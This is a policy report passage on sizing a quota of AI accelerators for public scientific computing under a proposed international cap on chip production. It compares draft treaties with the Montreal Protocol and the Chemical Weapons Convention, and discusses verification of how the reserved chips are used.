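The lowest level keeps the stock of accelerators at its present size. The planned level covers the announced machines and the smaller clusters that usually go with them. The expanded level is twice the planned one. Giving researchers twice as much computing time requires twice as many machines, and maintaining that larger stock requires twice as many purchases each year.

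| Level | Low (H100e a year) | Central | High | Central, in Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 51,000 | 86,000 | 150,000 | 9,800 |
| Planned growth | 100,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 | 34,000 |
| Expanded public research | 140,000 | 600,000 | 2,250,000 | 68,000 |

The expanded row multiplies the planned figures by 1.4, 2 and 3, which are close to the lowest, average and highest oversubscription ratios. It excludes a public machine for training the largest models. Its high figure is very unlikely, because it assumes that the flagships are at the top of their range, that the spending method estimates the stock correctly, and that Canada's shortage is typical of the world.

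The planned level is the best single guide to need, because governments have already committed money to most of the flagships behind it. Its weak point is the factor of three used to scale up from the flagships to all scientific machines, which rests on a stock estimate that could be a third too high or too low. Deliveries would also be less even than the averages suggest. By the central estimates, half of the flagships' H100e would arrive in 2027 and more than a third in 2030, when FugakuNEXT is due. No announced machine is due in 2029.

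## How large a set-aside would have to be

The size of a set-aside depends on how many accelerators science needs in a year, how many the world made in the year on which governments base the cap, and what fraction of that output they permit:

set-aside = yearly scientific need ÷ (cap × base-year output)

Suppose the base year is 2025, when makers sold about 13 million H100e, and science needs 200,000 a year, a little more than the spending method gives for 2025. If governments freeze output at the 2025 level, the cap is 1 and the set-aside is 200,000 ÷ 13 million, or 1.5%. Halving output doubles the set-aside to 3%, and cutting output to a tenth raises it to 15%. At a hundredth, factories would make 130,000 H100e a year, and science would need about 1.5 times that.

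The table applies the formula to three levels of need: replacing machines as they retire (86,000 H100e a year), building what governments plan (300,000) and doubling those plans (600,000). The percentages are this report's own calculations.

| Cap, as a share of 2025 output | Output allowed (H100e) | Replacement only | Planned growth | Planned growth, range | Expanded research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
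| 100% | 13 million | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.8–5.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 6.5 million | 1.3% | 4.6% | 1.5–12% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 1.3 million | 6.6% | 23% | 8–58% | 46% |
| 1% | 130,000 | 66% | 2.3 times all output | 77% to 5.8 times all output | 4.6 times all output |

Laboratories want the same number of chips in every row, but total output shrinks. Science would need all of it if the cap fell to 0.7% of 2025 output at the replacement level, 2.3% at the planned level or 4.6% at the expanded level. Governments can concede a science quota without much argument if they expect a freeze, but if they expect a deep cut, they are deciding who gets a large part of the world's new chips.

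The estimate of need is less certain than the estimate of output. If 2025 output was between 11 and 16 million H100e, the planned set-aside under a freeze would be between 1.9% and 2.7%. Uncertainty about need gives a wider range, from 0.8% to 5.8%.

The base year matters because output grows so fast. A freeze at the 2025 level would cut 2026 output by about 60%. If negotiators used 2026 as the base, with its output of 33 million H100e, every percentage in the table would fall by a factor of 2.5. The planned level would then require a set-aside of 0.9% under a freeze and 9% after a cut to a tenth of base-year output.

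The formula also shows why a treaty should fix the set-aside as a quantity rather than a percentage of output. Suppose negotiators choose 2.3%, which covers the planned machines under a freeze, and governments later tighten the cap to a tenth of the frozen output. Science would then get about 30,000 H100e a year, roughly a third of what it needs to replace retiring machines, and its stock would shrink towards a third of its present size. Reserving science's historical share of 0.9% would fall short even under a freeze, because laboratories would get 117,000 H100e a year, which covers replacement but is only two-fifths of the planned level.

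### What published proposals would cap

Several published proposals would limit the training of AI models but not the manufacture of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, would ban AI systems above a threshold that starts at 10^24 training operations and regulate those above 10^21. Governments would report the size and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. The draft has no exemption or quota for scientific computing, and doesn't need one because it doesn't cap chip production. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would agree limits on AI computation with member governments, and the custodians of AI hardware would report their usage to it.

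*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) does include a possible production cap. The draft would let an executive council, initially the United States and China, limit the yearly production of AI chips to stop any country from building so much factory capacity that it could leave the agreement and race ahead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the risks of AI more capable than humans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of what governments could sign.

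Scher and colleagues give no figure for the limit, but they say it should "allow replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". The world had about 53 million H100e in late 2026. Replacing them would take roughly 8.8 million a year, or 68% of 2025 output, if chips last six years, and roughly 13 million, or all of 2025 output, if they last four. A cap of about this size would fall in the top half of the table, and the planned scientific machines would need between 2.3% and 3.4% of it.

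The bottom row is closer to the fallback that Scher and colleagues discuss, a ban on all new AI chips if inspectors can't monitor the factories. With no new chips to set aside, laboratories would have to draw on existing ones. The planned level of 300,000 H100e is 0.6% of the 2026 stock, so governments could meet it by moving only about one chip in 180 from company data centres to laboratories each year. The draft already has a procedure for moving chips, which requires 14 days' notice and approval by a technical body. But the chips would already be partly worn, and many would be B300s, which are nearly useless for double-precision simulation.

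The draft by Scher and colleagues permits and encourages research in climate modelling, materials science and drug discovery, but it gives scientists no claim to hardware. It also places every cluster above 16 H100e under inspection and lists "every supercomputer" among the examples. If the executive council did cap production, "approved applications" would presumably include science, but laboratories would compete for chips with every other approved use.

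### Years when several machines arrive

The grid above uses yearly averages, but the announced flagships will arrive unevenly. If all other scientific machines take a steady 200,000 H100e a year, the total varies by a factor of two from year to year. The last column below assumes a quota of 300,000 H100e a year, which laboratories can save for later years but can't draw on early.

| Year | Need (H100e) | Share under a freeze | Share after a cut to a tenth | Orders still waiting at year's end (H100e) |
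|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 403,000 | 3.1% | 31% | 103,000 |
| 2028 | 245,000 | 1.9% | 19% | 48,000 |
| 2029 | 200,000 | 1.5% | 15% | 0 (52,000 saved) |
| 2030 | 352,000 | 2.7% | 27% | 0 |

Letting laboratories save unused quota would exactly cover the 2030 peak but would not help in 2027, because they would have nothing saved when the scheme starts. A quarter of the chips due in 2027 would arrive about a year late. Letting laboratories borrow up to about a third of a year's quota from later years would remove the delay. But if every machine due in 2027 were at the top of its estimated size range, that year's need would be 650,000 H100e, more than double the average, and borrowing a third would be far from enough.

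An annual set-aside would be harder for single countries to work with than for the world as a whole, because one country's purchases are more uneven. FugakuNEXT would take 152,000 H100e in one year, or 12% of world output if production were cut to a tenth, and Japan might then buy nothing of that size for a decade. A country could not build such a machine under a national quota unless it could carry over unused quota from earlier years.

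Laboratories should save the right to buy chips rather than stockpile chips. Nobody can train a model with an unused right, so it adds little of the danger that Scher and colleagues want to avoid. Factories would need spare capacity in the year when laboratories use their rights, but under a freeze the 2027 peak exceeds the average by less than 1% of output.

### Which chips the quota delivers

A quota measured in 8-bit computing power can be filled without providing enough double-precision computing for simulation. The table uses the peak speeds in the first section to show how much double-precision performance 100,000 H100e of quota would provide with each chip. For comparison, Frontier's accelerators have a combined double-precision peak of about 1,840 petaflops.

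| Chip | Number of chips | Double precision (petaflops) | Compared with Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 517,000 | 24,800 | 13 times |
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 3,400 | 1.8 times |
| Nvidia Rubin | 11,300 | 370 | one-fifth |
| Nvidia B300 | 39,600 | 50 | one thirty-fifth |

Nobody would restart production of the MI250X for this purpose, but the range shows how much the quota needed depends on the chip. Matching Frontier would take 493,000 H100e of quota with Rubins, more than a year and a half of quota at the planned level, and 3.6 million with B300s, over a quarter of the world's 2025 accelerator production. Emulating double precision in software would narrow the gap for some programs.

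One remedy is to reserve part of the set-aside for chips with a minimum double-precision speed and measure that part in double precision. Another is to restrict chips to double precision. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body limit the numerical precision at which chips run, so that inspectors can tell AI from other work. An H100 limited to double precision could still train a model, but its matrix circuits would do 67 trillion operations a second instead of 989 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, about a fifteenth of the speed. Chips restricted this way could reasonably count for much less against a cap.

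That remedy suits only some laboratories. It would rule out the AI work that took 43% of the time in the sample of INCITE projects, and it would disable the 8-bit circuits that emulation depends on. Governments could also build machines from ordinary processors, as China did with LineShine, and leave the accelerator quota to others. Those machines would still be subject to inspection, but a limit on AI chips would probably not affect their production.

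A set-aside needs a price rule as well as a quantity, or laboratories will hold rights that they can't afford to use. The planned level would cost about $1.65 billion a year at $5,500 per H100e, a price that assumes chips keep getting cheaper. If a cap kept the price from falling below the roughly $16,000 that laboratories paid in 2026, the same money would buy 103,000 H100e, barely more than they need to replace old chips. Shortage is already raising prices without a cap. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

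### The dilemma of size

A quota of 2% of 2025 output would give public science 260,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and 400,000 at the end of 2024. The quota would be nearly as large as Colossus 1, xAI's data centre of about 300,000 H100e. Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. Over six years at 2025 output, the quota would add up to 1.56 million H100e, close to the 1.7 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

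Advocates of a generous quota can point out that it takes little from everyone else. Under a freeze the planned level is 2.3% of output, and since 2024 chip sales have grown by that much roughly every nine days. Companies would also keep the tens of millions of H100e they already own. A quota set too low is hard to correct, because laboratories order their largest machines years ahead. The quota would also help to get a treaty signed, because many governments have universities and a weather service but no leading AI company to protect. Scher and colleagues make a related point about their draft, which gives members access to chips that outsiders can't buy. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose preamble promises the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology to all members.

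The argument for a tight quota is that others could use the same chips to train AI models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 260,000 H100e could train a model that takes 7 million today. The draft would restrict research into better training methods for this reason, but a science quota that never shrinks relies on that restriction working.

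Once a cap makes chips scarce, every company will also want its machines to count as research, and that line is already hard to draw for machines that governments and companies share, such as Lux and Solstice. If laboratories can buy reserved chips at a protected price while the shortage raises the price for companies, renting out those chips becomes profitable. Canada's Digital Research Alliance describes padded requests for free computing time, which suggests that laboratories will also ask for more chips than they need.

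Much of this argument is about monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which their draft bans training. At the same rate per chip, 260,000 H100e would get there in about 65 minutes. With the quota cut to the replacement level of 86,000, it would take a little over three hours. Any quota large enough to be useful to science would also be large enough for banned training, so safety depends mainly on whether inspectors check what the machines do.

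If output were cut to a tenth of its 2025 level, the planned machines would take 23% of all new chips, and the science quota would be the obvious place for a dishonest government to hide a forbidden project. A set-aside at the replacement level, 6.6% of new chips, is easier to defend in that case. It would keep public science at its present size while every other buyer got fewer chips.

### Two bans that left room for science

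Two treaties ban the production of dangerous chemicals but still let scientists have some. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and restricts the substances they contain.

The Montreal Protocol required production of chlorofluorocarbons and carbon tetrachloride to end worldwide by 2010, except for exempt uses. Under one exemption, laboratories may use the chemicals for calibrating instruments, as solvents in chemical analysis, and in biochemical research, according to FindLaw's copy of the American rule. The exemption has no fixed ceiling. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) puts laboratory consumption at 349 tonnes in 2010 and 100 tonnes in 2024, of which 96 were carbon tetrachloride.

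The member governments controlled the exemption by removing uses from it. They excluded laboratory refrigerators, the cleaning of electronic parts and the preservation of archives (Ozone Secretariat, 2019). From 2002 they also excluded tests for oil in water, tests for tar in road-paving materials and forensic fingerprinting. Eventually they decided that the administrative effort of reviewing uses one at a time was "not commensurate with the environmental benefit" (decision published by the Ozone Secretariat), and they extended the exemption indefinitely beyond 2021. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2021) put the extension into American law.

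Laboratories were always a small exception. Factories still made almost 596,000 tonnes of phased-out substances in 2024, and 93% of that was feedstock, which the chemical industry turns into other products. Laboratory use equals about 0.02% of the total. Under an accelerator cap, the counterpart to feedstock would be the commercial uses that negotiators approve, such as running existing AI models. Exempting those uses could allow far more computing power than any dispute about the science quota involves.

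The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter and sets numerical limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents and blister agents. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows each member state to hold at most one tonne at any time, and to acquire at most one tonne in a year, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state must make them at a single small facility, with reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres each, but it may approve other sites that make up to 10 kilograms a year. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare it or admit inspectors. Larger sites must declare their production for the year within 90 days of its end, forecast the next year's production and accept inspections.

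Size was not a problem for either treaty, because scientists needed so little. Japan's laboratories used 7.9 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in 2025, weighted by the damage it does to ozone, which is 0.01% of the 74,879 tonnes the country consumed in 1989, the base year. The same share of 2025 accelerator output would be about 1,400 H100e, little more than a quarter of Isambard-AI phase 2. Under a freeze, science needs between 0.7% and 4.6% of accelerator output, 60 to 400 times the share that Japan's laboratories used.

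Accelerators also have no clear gap between a harmless amount and a dangerous one. A military stockpile of nerve agent runs to thousands of tonnes, so a country that cheats within its one-tonne allowance gains little. But a supercomputer for climate research is already large enough to train a powerful model. Schedule 1 chemicals also have "little to no use" outside what the convention prohibits, according to the British government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, while almost any company would find a use for an idle accelerator.

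Equal national allowances wouldn't work for accelerators either. If the convention's 193 member states split the planned 300,000 H100e equally, each would get about 1,550, too few for any of the announced flagships. A split by past purchases would lock in the United States' lead, since the country holds 64% of the computing power in the twelve largest scientific machines and, Epoch AI estimates, 72% of all AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there.

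The convention limits both what a state acquires and what it holds. A set-aside for accelerators would need both limits even more, because laboratories use chemicals up, while an accelerator works for six years and can switch from simulation to AI training overnight. With a limit on yearly purchases alone, the stock could grow to six times the yearly quota, or 1.8 million H100e at the planned level.

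### Conditions a quota could carry

Eligibility could follow the definition of a scientific machine used for the count. Shared machines such as Lux could be split between the science quota and the commercial allocation according to how their time is used. A list of excluded uses, like the Montreal Protocol's, could supplement the definition, since it is easier to agree that training a general-purpose chatbot isn't science than to define science. Governments would have to decide separately whether weapons laboratories qualify.

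Inspectors can check a limit on the size of each machine, but it would restrict computation less than it appears to. A ceiling of 50,000 H100e would permit El Capitan and forbid Alice Recoque, Doudna and FugakuNEXT at their estimated sizes, yet it would still let a machine reach 10^24 operations in under six hours. To make that take a year, the ceiling would have to be 32 H100e, or four ordinary servers. A better reason for a limit is to keep any single site from becoming worth seizing. For that purpose, it could be set above the largest machine that science has a good case for, which for now is FugakuNEXT at about 152,000 H100e.

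A set-aside has to rely mostly on reporting. Scher and colleagues propose that governments register every cluster above 16 H100e, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and update the register every 90 days. Broken or surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. That rule would suit a replacement quota because it would stop a laboratory from claiming new chips while its old ones went elsewhere. Operators of large machines would also declare the work they run, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check it. Public centres could do this more easily than most companies because they already award computing time project by project.

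The low threshold would burden small users most. Sixteen H100s are two ordinary servers, and the world's leading universities each have an average of roughly 28 H100e in clusters too small for the TOP500. *article v chip consolidation*, a version of the same text on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, justifies the threshold with the same two-year calculation. It acknowledges that clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Small clusters might have to move into a monitored data centre, where their owners would use them remotely. A lighter regime, like the convention's for laboratories below 100 grams, would cover little computing power, because these small clusters hold about 28,000 H100e in total, 8% of the scientific stock. The risk is that someone could link many of them, so the draft treats networked chips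 as one cluster.

Under the draft, AI training for science would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any run above 10^22 operations. El Capitan would pass that level in about four minutes and the University of Washington's 192 H200s in about 15 hours. Training an AI weather model on 300 H100s for three weeks would take about 5 × 10^23 operations, which is within the permitted range but 50 times the approval threshold. Scher and colleagues allow the technical body to presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology. Without a similar presumption for weather and climate models, a laboratory could have all the chips it needs and still be delayed by waiting for approval.

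Any figure would need a review date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing treaties and finds it unclear what conditions should determine when to relax limits on AI. It is also unclear when a science quota should shrink or grow. Better training methods would be a reason to shrink it or tighten inspection. A sustained rise in rejected requests for computing time would be a reason to enlarge it, provided that reviewers first adjust for applicants requesting more time than they need.
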